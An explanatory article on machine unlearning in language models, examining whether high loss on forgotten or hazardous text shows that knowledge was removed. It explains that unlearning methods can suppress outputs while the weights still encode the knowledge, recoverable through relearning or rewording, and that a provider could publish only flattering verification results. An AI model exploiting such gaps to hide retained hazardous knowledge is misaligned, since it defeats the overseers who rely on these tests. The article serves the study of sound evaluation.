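# Surprisal as a test of unlearning: whether a model's loss on hazardous text shows that knowledge was removed

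## What is surprisal, and what would it mean for a model to have unlearned something?

Machine unlearning techniques aim to make a trained language model behave as if it had never been trained on some of its text. Developers may use them because a person has asked for personal data to be deleted, a publisher has objected to the use of its books, or they don't want the model to help with weapons or cyberattacks. Retraining a large model from scratch without that text usually costs too much, so developers adjust the finished model instead, and someone then has to check whether the adjustment worked. One of the least compute-intensive checks is to measure surprisal, which is how improbable the adjusted model makes the text it was meant to unlearn.

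### Surprisal and its units

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. At each position it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The surprisal of the token that does come next is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it:

surprisal of a token = −log p(token | all earlier tokens)

A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and surprisal rises without limit as the probability falls towards zero. The term doesn't imply that the model experiences surprise. Surprisal is also called log-loss or negative log-likelihood, and pretraining adjusts the model's weights to reduce its average over the training text. A surprisal test therefore uses the same quantity that the model learned its facts by minimizing.

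Logarithms to base 2 give surprisal in bits, and natural logarithms give it in nats. One nat is about 1.44 bits. Bits are easier to think in because each extra bit means the model gave the token half as much probability.

The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on those before it. Logarithms turn the product into a sum, so the surprisal of a passage is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. Dividing this sum by the number of tokens gives an average, in bits per token, that can be compared between texts of different lengths. Perplexity expresses the same average as 2 raised to the power of the bits per token. The textbook chapter *N-gram Language Models* illustrates this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of one third has a perplexity of 3 on any text, or about 1.58 bits per token,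 because there are three equally likely options at every step. A model that gives red a probability of 0.8 and the other two colours 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on "red red red red blue", or about 0.92 bits per token. According to the chapter, two models' perplexities are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary. Bits per byte, a related measure, is one way around this limit.

Averaging surprisal over a passage can also hide the effect of a missing fact. Suppose a 100-token passage contains one fact, and not knowing it raises a model's surprisal by 3.58 bits at the decisive token. The average rises by less than 0.04 bits per token. This is why experiments on single facts usually score only the answer.

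### Twelve birth cities

An experiment in *Compared to What?* (Kaleem, 2026) uses 156 fictional people, each born in one of twelve real cities. Each city's name is a single token, so the model predicts the whole birthplace in one step. Suppose a model knows nothing about one of these people and spreads its probability evenly over the twelve cities. The true city then gets a probability of 1/12, so its surprisal is log₂ 12, or 3.58 bits (2.48 nats). The table compares this with two other invented cases.

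| State of the model | Probability of the true city | Bits | Nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 0.99 | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Spreads probability evenly | 1/12 | 3.58 | 2.48 |
| Avoids the answer after training | 1/10,000 | 13.3 | 9.21 |

The last row shows what is usually called over-suppression. A model with no information about a person has no reason to rank that person's true city below the other eleven. If the true city is consistently far less probable than it would be under ignorance, the model's output depends on which city is true.

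Real models that lack a fact don't spread their probability evenly, as in the second row. Kaleem trained versions of two small models, GPT-2 Small and Qwen3-0.6B-Base, without the facts in question, and their average surprisal at the true city was 9.0 and 11.4 nats respectively. They had put high probability on a wrong city or given probability to words that aren't cities, and such misses weigh heavily in an average of logarithms. So 9.21 nats, which looks like avoidance in the table, is roughly the average for a GPT-2 Small that never learned the facts. When Kaleem taught the same model the facts and then applied an unlearning method, the averages in two runs were 33 and 36 nats.

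### What unlearning aims at

The standard formulation of unlearning, used in *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), divides a model's training data into a forget set, which the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains everything else. Unlearning succeeds to the extent that the adjusted model behaves like the retrained reference, a model trained in the same way on the retain set alone.

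Training involves chance, so two retrained models will differ slightly. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) therefore defines unlearning in terms of distributions over models. Exact unlearning must produce the same distribution as retraining would. Approximate unlearning need only come within some tolerance of that distribution, with the distance measured on the models' weights or their behaviour. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a survey of verification methods, similarly distinguishes parametric evidence, which comes from a model's weights, from behavioural evidence, which comes from its responses to inputs and so includes surprisal.

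Under this definition, a model that has unlearned something should have the same loss on the forgotten answers as the reference model. In the birth-city experiment, the reference model has still learned what a birthplace is, which cities tend to follow the prompt, and where the retained people were born, and these determine how much surprisal it assigns to the forgotten answers. A model with higher surprisal than the reference fails to match it, as does a model with lower surprisal.

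This scheme fits hazardous knowledge badly because nobody can list every document from which a model learned something useful about pathogens or software exploits. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) tried to remove such knowledge using biology papers and code-repository documents as samples of the topic, and judged success by the model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Yoon and colleagues would not call this unlearning, because where the topic ends is a policy choice. In their example, a model should forget that Paris is the capital of France, which leaves open whether it should also forget that the Eiffel Tower stands in the capital of France. A model may also infer a forgotten fact from facts it retains, however carefully the forget set is chosen.

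Even a perfectly retrained reference model shows only the effect of leaving out certain text, and it may still have the corresponding ability. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a model trained without any copyrighted images of Spiderman might still produce pictures that resemble him, because generative models can generalize beyond their training data.

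### Three methods

Gradient ascent is the oldest and crudest approach. Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the surprisal of the training text, and gradient ascent reverses the sign of that adjustment to raise surprisal on the forget set. Surprisal has no upper limit, so the process has no natural stopping point. Zhang and colleagues show that, in a simple classifier, an example keeps changing the weights just as strongly after the model has forgotten it. In their experiments on fictional authors, the model's general performance soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish, a failure they call catastrophic collapse. On the forget set, the model briefly became more like the retrained reference, then less like it as the loss kept rising.

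Their remedy, negative preference optimisation (NPO), puts a brake on the ascent. Write p for the probability that the model now gives a forgotten answer, p₀ for the probability that it gave before unlearning, and β for a positive constant that the experimenter chooses. The NPO loss for that answer is

(2/β) · log(1 + (p/p₀)^β)

Differentiating this gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by a weight of 2/(1 + e^(βΔ)), where Δ is the rise in the answer's surprisal so far, in nats. The weight starts at 1 and falls as the answer becomes less probable. It falls more slowly when β is smaller, and as β approaches zero, NPO becomes gradient ascent. At β = 0.1, the value in Kaleem's experiments, the weight is still above one half after a rise of 10 nats and is close to a tenth after 30. The formula doesn't include the retrained reference, so nothing in it stops the ascent at the reference's level,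 and averages between 30 and 40 nats are about what one would expect from this method.

Representation misdirection (RMU), which Li and colleagues introduced, changes a language model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next as the model processes a token. It trains the model so that one chosen layer's activations on hazardous text move towards a large, fixed vector in a random direction. A second term in the training loss keeps the activations on ordinary text close to their original values. The method changes weights in only three layers.

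Gradient ascent and NPO act directly on the loss on the forgotten text. RMU never computes that loss, but surprisal rises as a side effect because the later layers receive input they cannot use. A surprisal test of the first two methods therefore measures the same quantity they optimise, and a good score may show little more than that the optimiser ran. Yoon and colleagues make the same complaint about evaluations that count failed answers, which give a built-in advantage to methods designed to block answers.

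### Retained, forgotten, never seen

The 156 fictional people fall into three groups. Kaleem's original model learned the birthplaces of 108 of them, and unlearning was meant to remove 48 of those birthplaces and keep the other 60. The remaining 48 people appeared in no training set. A fact can therefore be retained, forgotten or never seen, and a test of unlearning has to distinguish all three.

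Showing that a forgotten fact has a higher loss than a retained one is easy, and it establishes that the method had an effect. But under the definition of unlearning, forgotten facts should look like facts the model never met, so they must also be compared with unseen facts. Cohen, Nemcovsky and Mendelson (2025), in *REMIND*, trained a classifier to sort sentences into retained, forgotten and unseen, and found that the loss values of single sentences overlapped between the three classes. They separated the classes better by swapping some words for near neighbours and measuring how the loss changed. It hardly changed around forgotten sentences but varied a good deal around retained and unseen ones.

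If unlearning were perfect, no test could distinguish facts a model had forgotten from facts it had never seen. If a test can tell them apart, it has detected some trace, but that trace may be a side effect of the unlearning procedure rather than remaining knowledge. An unusually flat stretch of loss could well be such a side effect.

### Removal and suppression

Information has been removed from a model when it is no longer there in any recoverable form, and suppressed when the model still holds it but has stopped producing it. Bogen and colleagues treat removal and suppression as different goals, which call for different techniques and may satisfy different laws.

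Researchers disagree about what counts as removing knowledge rather than suppressing it. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, classifies gradient ascent as a removal-intended method because it changes the model's parameters, while Yoon and colleagues classify it, along with NPO, as suppression of output likelihood. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts both NPO and RMU as erasure on the grounds that no prompt brings the knowledge back, though it acknowledges that light further training can restore some of it. Li and colleagues, who developed RMU, allowed that it may obscure knowledge more than unlearn it. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) uses the strictest standard, with levels ranging from behavioural suppression through weakened internal traces to true forgetting, which requires equivalence to a retrained model. Much of this disagreement is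 about words. But for hazardous knowledge the strict sense of removal seems right, at least where outsiders can obtain the weights, because they can then train the model further as well as prompt it.

Suppression is possible because the parts of a model that store information and the parts that turn it into output can change independently. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) describes this in information-theoretic terms. There is an upper bound on how much an observer can learn about a secret from the model's output, which is also what surprisal is computed from, and making the final output stage insensitive to the secret can push that bound very low. There is also a lower bound on how much information about the secret the internal activations carry, and it depends only on the layers below the output stage.

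Kaleem demonstrated the argument with a real model. He took a model that had learned the birth cities and ran NPO on it, but allowed only the top of the network to change. In one version, which used GPT-2 Small, he froze the first eleven of the twelve blocks. Their activations remained identical to the original model's for every input, so whatever those blocks had encoded about the people the model was trained to forget was still there.

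### From surprise to absence

Loss tests of unlearning are based on the expectation that a model lacking a fact has no basis for favouring the right answer, so that answer should have high surprisal. This reasoning is sound for detecting failed unlearning. If a model assigns very low surprisal to a fact it was meant to forget, that is strong evidence that it still has the fact, once we have ruled out lucky guesses and facts that follow from retained material.

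High surprisal doesn't show that a model has lost a fact, because surprisal can rise for other reasons. An early version of Kaleem's code padded short prompts in a way that shifted their positions, and the surprisal of a fact that the model knew rose from 0.0012 nats to 3.94, worse than an even guess among twelve cities. General damage to the model can also raise surprisal. In GPT-2 Small, NPO raised the surprisal of the birth cities of people from the never-taught group by about 16 nats in one run and 17 in the other, although the model had nothing about them to forget. Surprisal also depends on wording. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang and Yeung (2026) found that methods that work through the loss tend to suppress a fact only in the phrasings they trained on and leave it recoverable in others.

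A model may also have learned to avoid an answer that it still encodes. Among the GPT-2 models in Kaleem's comparison, the one with eleven frozen blocks gave the forgotten cities the highest average surprisal, 46 nats.

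## Which tests of unlearning already rely on loss?

Many published tests of unlearning use the probabilities a model gives to tokens. They differ mainly in what they compare those probabilities with. The comparison may be with the same model before unlearning, false answers to the same question, text the model never saw, or a model retrained without the data to be forgotten. A model can pass one of these comparisons and fail another.

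### Raw loss on the forget set

The most direct measure is the average surprisal of the forget set, or its perplexity. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *TOFU*, report it as a probability adjusted for length. TOFU stands for Task of Fictitious Unlearning, a benchmark of 200 invented authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each. The score for an answer is

P(answer | question)^(1 / number of tokens in the answer)

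An answer with an average loss of 1 bit per token scores 0.5, and one with an average loss of 10 bits scores about 0.001. Without a reference model, an experimenter can only compare the score with its value before unlearning, and the model passes if the score has dropped a lot.

When a model picks the likeliest token at each step, it may stop producing an answer it was meant to forget, yet still give that answer the same probability as before. Measuring loss on the answer catches this failure. Maini and colleagues included probability among their metrics partly for this reason, but they didn't use it to judge forgetting, because two reference models trained from different random seeds can give the same answer different probabilities.

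In *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025) trained three reference models without the facts about an invented author, Hsiao Yun-Hwa, and compared their predictions for the profession of the author's father. The guess "a professional videographer" had a surprisal of 1.2 nats in one model, which favoured it, and 2.8 and 6.4 nats in the other two, so the random seed alone can produce a gap of five nats. After unlearning, the same guess had a surprisal of 25.1 nats with NPO and 1,856 nats with gradient ascent, far outside the range that seeds produce.

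### The truth ratio and forget quality

Maini and colleagues' alternative was to compare several answers within one model. For each question, GPT-4 wrote a paraphrase of the correct answer and five false answers in the same form. One question concerns the genre in which the invented author Carmen Montenegro writes. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the false answers is romance. The truth ratio is

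R = (average length-adjusted probability of the false answers) / (length-adjusted probability of the paraphrased correct answer)

A ratio near 0 means the model assigns a much higher probability to the true answer than to false ones, and a ratio of 1 means it assigns them equal probability. The test uses a paraphrase of the true answer because training inflates the probability of the exact wording in the training set.

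*Replay What Matters* (2026) still uses this measure, with a geometric mean over the false answers. The logarithm of this version is the true answer's surprisal, in bits per token, minus the average surprisal of the false answers. General damage that raises both by the same amount therefore leaves the measure unchanged.

A ratio of 1 isn't necessarily the right target, since a model that never met Montenegro may still find historical fiction a likelier guess than romance. Maini and colleagues therefore compute the ratio for every forgotten question, once in the unlearned model and once in a retrained reference, and compare the two sets of ratios with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Let F(r) be the share of questions whose ratio is at most r. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two models' curves:

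D = max over r of |F_unlearned(r) − F_reference(r)|

The p-value of this test, called forget quality, is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two sets of ratios came from the same distribution. A high p-value counts as a pass. Comparing a reference model with one that had learned all the authors gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹, so the test can detect a complete failure to unlearn. None of the four baseline methods did well. With two authors to forget, no version of Llama-2-7B scored above 0.01, and with more authors, the models that scored well had become unusable.

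A high p-value means only that the test found no difference. A forget set covering two authors has 40 questions, which gives the test much less power than the 400 questions in the largest forget set.

Cho and colleagues later found a more serious problem. They used gradient ascent to unlearn two of the authors from Llama-3.1-8B, and reported forget quality on a logarithmic scale where 0 is best. The score improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still reproduced some of the original answers word for word. When they used the original answers instead of the paraphrases in the calculation, the score fell to −31.05. The paraphrases were meant to make the measure fairer, but they hid the fact that the model could still reproduce the original wording.

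Their own measure, FADE, has no fixed answers. It samples 100 answers to each question from each model and checks how probable the other model makes them:

FADE = average of log(p_ref / p_unl) over the reference's answers + average of log(p_unl / p_ref) over the unlearned model's answers

Two identical models have a FADE score of zero. In practice, the target is the small score between two reference models with different seeds. None of the five methods Cho and colleagues tried came close to this target, and running gradient ascent for longer moved the score further from it. FADE responds to any departure from the reference, including gibberish and refusals. A high score therefore shows that the unlearned model differs from the reference, but it doesn't show that the fact is still in the model.

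### Membership inference

Another family of tests, called membership inference, comes from privacy research. Researchers use them to work out whether a particular text was in a model's training data. The basic version predicts that any text with a loss below a set threshold was in the training data.

This produces many false alarms because some texts are easy for any model to predict and others are hard, whether or not the model trained on them, as *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) explains. A standard software licence will have a low loss in almost any model, while a list of random serial numbers may have a high loss even in a model that trained on it once. Large pretraining corpora worsen the problem because a model typically trains on a document only a few times among trillions of tokens, which may lower its loss by much less than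 loss normally varies between easy and hard documents.

The likelihood ratio attack, LiRA, corrects for difficulty. It trains many extra models, some with the text and some without it, and records the loss that each gives to the text. It then compares two probabilities:

P(observed loss | trained with the text) / P(observed loss | trained without it)

*Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) used 128 such models in its main experiments and found that attacks of this kind can succeed on pretrained language models. A model's loss therefore carries information about what it trained on, but a single threshold extracts that information poorly, and few auditors could afford to train 128 copies of a large model.

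Corrections that need less compute use the model's own output. Min-K% Prob averages the log-probabilities of only the least likely tokens in a text, such as the bottom 20%, on the theory that unseen text is more likely to contain a few very surprising ones. The Zlib score divides the loss by the text's size after ordinary file compression, a rough measure of its difficulty.

### The privacy-leakage score in MUSE

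In *MUSE*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2024) turned membership inference into a test of unlearning. Their benchmark uses the Harry Potter books and BBC news articles. They divided the news articles at random into texts to forget, texts to retain, and a holdout set that the model never trained on. The random division makes the forgotten and holdout articles about equally difficult.

Their test scores every text with Min-K% Prob and computes an AUROC, the chance that a random member of one group scores higher than a random member of another. With the signs they use, this amounts to the chance that a forgotten text looks more surprising than a holdout text. The privacy-leakage score, PrivLeak, compares it with the same figure for a retrained reference:

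PrivLeak = (AUROC_unlearned − AUROC_retrained) / AUROC_retrained

Papers usually report PrivLeak as a percentage. The reference model's AUROC should be close to 0.5, since it was trained on neither group of texts. If unlearning leaves the forgotten texts too familiar and the unlearned model's AUROC is 0.1, PrivLeak is −80. If unlearning makes them abnormally surprising and the AUROC is 0.95, PrivLeak is +90. A model passes if its score is near zero, so PrivLeak, unlike raw loss, counts over-suppression as a failure.

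Lee and colleagues tested eight algorithms and found that most of them reduced both verbatim recall and correct answers to questions, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. NPO was among the best at stopping recall but often failed on leakage. *GROM* (2026) found the same pattern on the news articles, where NPO's leakage score was above 100. A score that high means nearly every forgotten article had become more surprising to the model than nearly every holdout article.

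*GROM*'s own method scored −3.80, almost a perfect pass. It selected layers 28 to 31 to edit, so the lower layers would stay unchanged, as in Kaleem's frozen-block model. The score is also noisy. *EvoMU* (2026) cautions that Min-K% Prob depends on which texts the evaluation includes and can vary a good deal between random samples.

### Generalized and relative exposure

Exposure began as a measure of memorization. An experimenter plants random strings, called canaries, in the training data and ranks each canary's loss among the losses of n similar strings that the model never saw. A canary's exposure is log₂ n − log₂(rank). With 10,000 comparison strings, a canary with the lowest loss scores 13.3 bits, and one in the middle of the ranking scores 1 bit.

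Baluta, Lamblin and colleagues (2024), in *Unlearning in- vs. out-of-distribution data in LLMs under gradient-based methods*, adapted this to unlearning. They replaced the rank with a smoother quantity. If L(x) is the total surprisal of a forgotten string x, and L(r) that of a comparison string r, then

g(x) = average over r of L(x) / (L(x) + L(r))

This is about one half when x is as surprising as the comparison strings, and it approaches zero as the model memorizes x. Generalized exposure compares the retrained reference with the unlearned model:

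GenEx(x) = log g_reference(x) − log g_unlearned(x)

Strictly, each g is an average over many training runs. A score of zero is a pass. A positive score means that the string is still more familiar than it would be to the reference, and a negative score means over-suppression. In base-2 logarithms, and with g at one half in the reference, memorization can raise the score without limit, but over-suppression cannot lower it below −1. The measure also does not detect some general damage, because doubling the surprisal of every string leaves g unchanged.

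Generalized exposure is more firmly linked to the definition of unlearning than most of these measures are. Under one formal definition, the probability of any outcome may differ between unlearned and retrained models by a factor of at most e^ε. The absolute value of generalized exposure, in nats, is a lower bound on ε, so a large value shows that unlearning fell short. A value of zero does not rule out a difference on some other measurement. Baluta and colleagues trained only one reference model and one original model, so their figures are rough estimates of this bound.

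Relative exposure avoids the need for a retrained reference model by replacing g_reference(x) with the original model's average g on strings that resemble x but were not in its training data. This works only if those strings are about as difficult as x would have been for a model that had never seen it. In the paper's experiments, relative exposure tracked unlearning about as well as the version that uses a reference model.

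They tested both measures on a translation model with 220 million parameters. Gradient ascent on random ten-character canaries hardly affected translation quality, but after one pass the canaries' average exposure was still above 1, a factor of two from the target. Exposure fell much faster for ordinary sentence pairs, but translation quality fell too. The final distribution of those sentences' perplexities was also quite unlike the reference's, which average exposure would not reveal.

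### Two models and one question

Suppose a model has learned that an invented musician, Odran Velk, played the viola. The table gives invented surprisals, in bits per token, for a retrained reference model and for two models after unlearning. All the answers are the same length.

| | Reference | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answer, wording used in training | 6 | 14 | 0.1 |
| True answer, paraphrased | 6 | 2 | 6 |
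| Each false answer | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Similar answers about unseen people | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Truth ratio | 1 | 0.125 | 1 |
| Generalized exposure (bits) | 0 | −0.49 | 4.9 |

Model A passes on raw loss because the answer it was trained on is now very improbable. It fails on the truth ratio because it assigns a paraphrase of the true answer eight times the per-token probability of a false answer. Its exposure is slightly negative, which suggests over-suppression and does not reveal that the fact is still available in other words.

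Model B has the same truth ratio as the reference. If all its forgotten questions were like this one, its forget quality would be perfect, even though it can recite every answer in the original wording. Raw loss and exposure both detect this retained knowledge. Model B is an exaggerated version of what Cho and colleagues saw after gradient ascent. Both models would fail PrivLeak computed on the trained wording, with scores of about +100 for Model A and −100 for Model B.

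A service provider could exploit disagreements like these. Xue and colleagues warn that it could publish only the verification results that make its deletion look complete.

### REMIND and small rewordings

REMIND, the word-swapping test by Cohen and colleagues, is one response to the dependence on wording. In their main experiments, they swap each word or word-piece of a sentence with a 30% probability, choosing the replacement from its 20 nearest neighbours in GPT-2's vocabulary. They make 15 such variants of each sentence and summarize the losses in 14 numbers, including the original sentence's loss, the average, highest and lowest loss among the variants, and how steeply the loss changes between them. The classifier that sorts the sentences must first be trained on labelled examples, up to 1,000 for each benchmark.

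Across their benchmarks, the better of two classifiers separated forgotten sentences from retained and unseen ones with an AUROC of 0.81, or 0.72 when the sentences had been rephrased. Plain loss scored 0.49 and 0.47 respectively, no better than chance. The comparison puts plain loss at somewhat of a disadvantage, because forgotten sentences tended to fall between the other two groups, and no single score can rank a middle group above both of the others. Plain loss was better at identifying unseen sentences, with an AUROC of 0.71, compared with 0.85 for REMIND.

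The averages also combine very different results. On WMDP, the benchmark for hazardous knowledge, REMIND identified forgotten text with an AUROC of about 0.95 after RMU and at least 0.98 after another method, ELM. WMDP has no holdout set, so Cohen and colleagues used its test set instead, and the classifier may partly have learned to tell two kinds of text apart. The AUROC was only 0.54 to 0.58 on TOFU with ten authors to forget, and 0.57 to 0.59 on the Harry Potter books.

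The score near 0.5 in the Harry Potter case probably doesn't mean that unlearning worked, although such a score could in principle. REMIND was no better at recognizing the retained text, with an AUROC of 0.51 to 0.53, so the test seems to have been too weak there to show much about the unlearning.

### Testing the tests

Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) evaluated the measures themselves in *OpenUnlearning*. They first tested each metric's faithfulness, which is its AUROC in separating models that know a set of facts from models that don't. For this test, they trained 30 versions of a small Llama model with the facts about 20 TOFU authors and 30 without, varying the learning rate, the length of training and the form of the text. Some models, for example, learned the facts from paraphrases or biographies.

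They then took about 400 models that had gone through unlearning, kept those that were still useful and that the metric in question had passed, and disturbed them in two ways. Quantization rounds a model's weights to fewer bits, here four, and adds no information. If the forgotten facts seem to return afterwards, the metric had missed them. Relearning trains the model briefly on the forgotten facts, and the score compares how fast they return with how fast a reference model picks them up:

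robustness to relearning = (rise in the reference's score) / (rise in the unlearned model's score), capped at 1

The table shows results for the metrics that use token probabilities and for extraction strength, which ranked first overall. Extraction strength measures how little of an answer the model needs as a prompt to complete the rest correctly. The overall score is a harmonic mean, so one poor result pulls it down sharply.

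| Metric | Faithfulness | Quantization | Relearning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction strength | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.68 | 0.85 |
| Truth ratio | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.43 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a paraphrase | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| Membership inference, Zlib | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Membership inference, Min-K% | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
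| Membership inference, plain loss | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Membership inference, Min-K%++ | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.61 |

Plain loss scores 0.93 for faithfulness here, despite its poor record on pretraining corpora. The models in this experiment were trained on their facts five or ten times, which leaves a much stronger trace than a brief appearance in a web crawl. The high faithfulness scores are also limited because all 60 models had either learned the facts or never been trained on them, and none had gone through unlearning. A metric can separate those two groups almost perfectly and still misjudge a model trained directly against that metric. The robustness columns are closer to that situation, and the membership-inference metrics score badly in them.

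*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026) repeated this comparison with 13 metrics on a model that handles images as well as text. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test was the most faithful metric but was less robust than the truth ratio. Min-K%++, a refinement of Min-K% Prob, again came last overall. BLEU, which counts overlapping words and doesn't use loss, had the best overall score.

Dorna and colleagues also used the metrics to rank eight unlearning methods, and the ranking depended heavily on whether they included privacy. Gradient ascent paired with ordinary training on the retain set came first when only forgetting and general usefulness counted, but last when privacy counted too. Its combined forgetting score, where higher means less remaining knowledge, was 0.97, compared with 0.31 for the retrained reference. Its privacy score, which measured how closely its membership-inference results matched the reference's,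 was 0.003 out of 1. With privacy included, SimNPO, a variant of NPO, ranked first, and its forgetting score of 0.32 was almost the same as the reference's.

They suggest stopping unlearning once a model's behaviour has returned to that level. But they tuned each method without the privacy scores, because those scores require a retrained reference model, and a developer who had one could deploy that model instead.

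## How does this differ from the bits-per-token measures used elsewhere?

Researchers also use average surprisal to measure how well a model compresses text, how fast AI developers are improving their models, and how much training data a model has memorized. In all three cases, low surprisal is evidence that a model has some information. A test of unlearning treats high surprisal as evidence that information was removed, which is harder to justify.

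### Surprisal as code length

A language model can compress text through a method called arithmetic coding. The coder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the token that actually comes first, divides that slice among the possible second tokens, and carries on to the end of the text. If three successive tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the final slice is 1/64 wide. The coder then stores the text as a binary number that falls inside the slice. A narrower slice takes more digits to pin down:

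code length in bits ≈ −log₂ p(text) = sum of the surprisals of its tokens

Here the sum is 1 + 2 + 3, or 6 bits. According to *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023), the real code is at most one bit longer than the total surprisal if the arithmetic is exact. Training a model to minimize its loss is therefore the same as training it to compress its training text.

Decoding the compressed text requires the same model that encoded it. *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (2024) points out that a strict code length would therefore include the size of the model's parameters, but comparisons between models usually leave it out. Without it, code length depends only on the probabilities the model gives to tokens, so it isn't affected by anything else in the weights, such as a fact that the lower layers encode but the output stage doesn't use.

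### Bits per byte

Tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens, differ between model families. A tokenizer with a larger vocabulary tends to split a text into fewer, longer tokens. Each token then carries more of the text's information, so its surprisal tends to be higher. The table uses invented figures for a 600-byte passage to show how this can mislead.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
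| Tokens in the passage | 150 | 120 |
| Bits per token | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Total bits | 300 | 288 |
| Bits per byte | 0.50 | 0.48 |

Model B looks worse per token, although it compresses the passage into fewer bits. Dividing the total bits by the number of bytes ranks the models correctly, because the size of the original text doesn't depend on the tokenizer. *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) expresses the same measure as a percentage of the text's original size. A byte is 8 bits, so dividing bits per byte by 8 gives 6.25% for model A and 6% for model B.

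Unlearning doesn't normally change a model's tokenizer, so per-token figures can be compared before and after unlearning, or between an unlearned model and a copy retrained from scratch. If an auditor has no such reference and uses a model from another family, which may have a different tokenizer, they would need to compare bits per byte or the total surprisal of each answer.

### Pretraining loss as a measure of progress

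In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist proposed average surprisal as a common measure of progress for AI developers. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes pretraining as training a compressor and argues that most of the other techniques in modern AI harness the intelligence this produces. OpenAI published a chart of average surprisal for 13 of its models on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of their training data. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains that the chart's "log-perplexity" is the average surprisal per token in natural logarithms, so its unit is the nat.

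According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 nats per token, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 started producing groundbreaking results in mathematics. These scores equal 1.43, 1.31 and 1.10 bits per token. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a post for the AI evaluation organization METR, fitted two straight lines to the data and found that the loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 nats a year after that.

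The units make even these results hard to compare. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase, warns that OpenAI's chart may not correct for a change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the newer tokenizer splits the same code into fewer tokens, the later models' per-token losses are higher than they would be with the old tokenizer, and the chart understates the progress between those two models. Anthropic published its own loss curve in December, but *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable, because each company used its own data and units.

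Pretraining loss also misses much of what makes a model capable. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, among other things. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a general index of capability.

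Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, measured the loss of 19 models with public weights on text newer than any of their training data. He corrected for differences between tokenizers and fitted a line that predicts capability from loss and release date. At a fixed loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half as fast as the best open models were improving overall. A model's loss on text about a subject may therefore be a poor guide to what it can do with that subject. This also affects work on removed biology knowledge that converts loss into an equivalent amount of training compute.

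### Bits stored per parameter

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, use code length to estimate how much of its training data a model has stored. Low surprisal alone doesn't show memorization, because it may come from a general ability. A model that can do arithmetic may predict the digits of 2¹⁰⁰ without having seen them in training. They therefore count only the bits that the model saves compared with a reference model. If S is the total surprisal of a text in bits, then

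bits memorized = S_reference − min(S_model, S_reference)

For ordinary text, bits-per-token measures use a reference model trained on a larger dataset that includes the text in question. This reference represents what a model can learn about language in general. In unlearning, the reference model must be retrained without the text.

"How much do language models memorize?" measured the total capacity of models with between 100,000 and 20 million parameters by training them on random sequences, which a model can only memorize. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried log₂ 2048 = 11 bits and each sequence carried 704. As the training set grew, the number of bits memorized rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

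This figure is a lower bound, since better training might let a model store more. It also depends on the set-up. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites Allen-Zhu and Li's earlier estimate of about 2 bits per parameter for synthetic facts, while *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) found 0.78 bits per parameter in an experiment with random labels.

If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter holds for GPT-2 Small, its 124 million parameters can store about 445 million bits. In Kaleem's experiment, identifying the right city out of twelve takes 3.58 bits, so the 48 birthplaces the model was meant to forget amount to 172 bits. That is about one part in 2.6 million of the model's capacity, so no estimate of the total could show whether the model still stores them.

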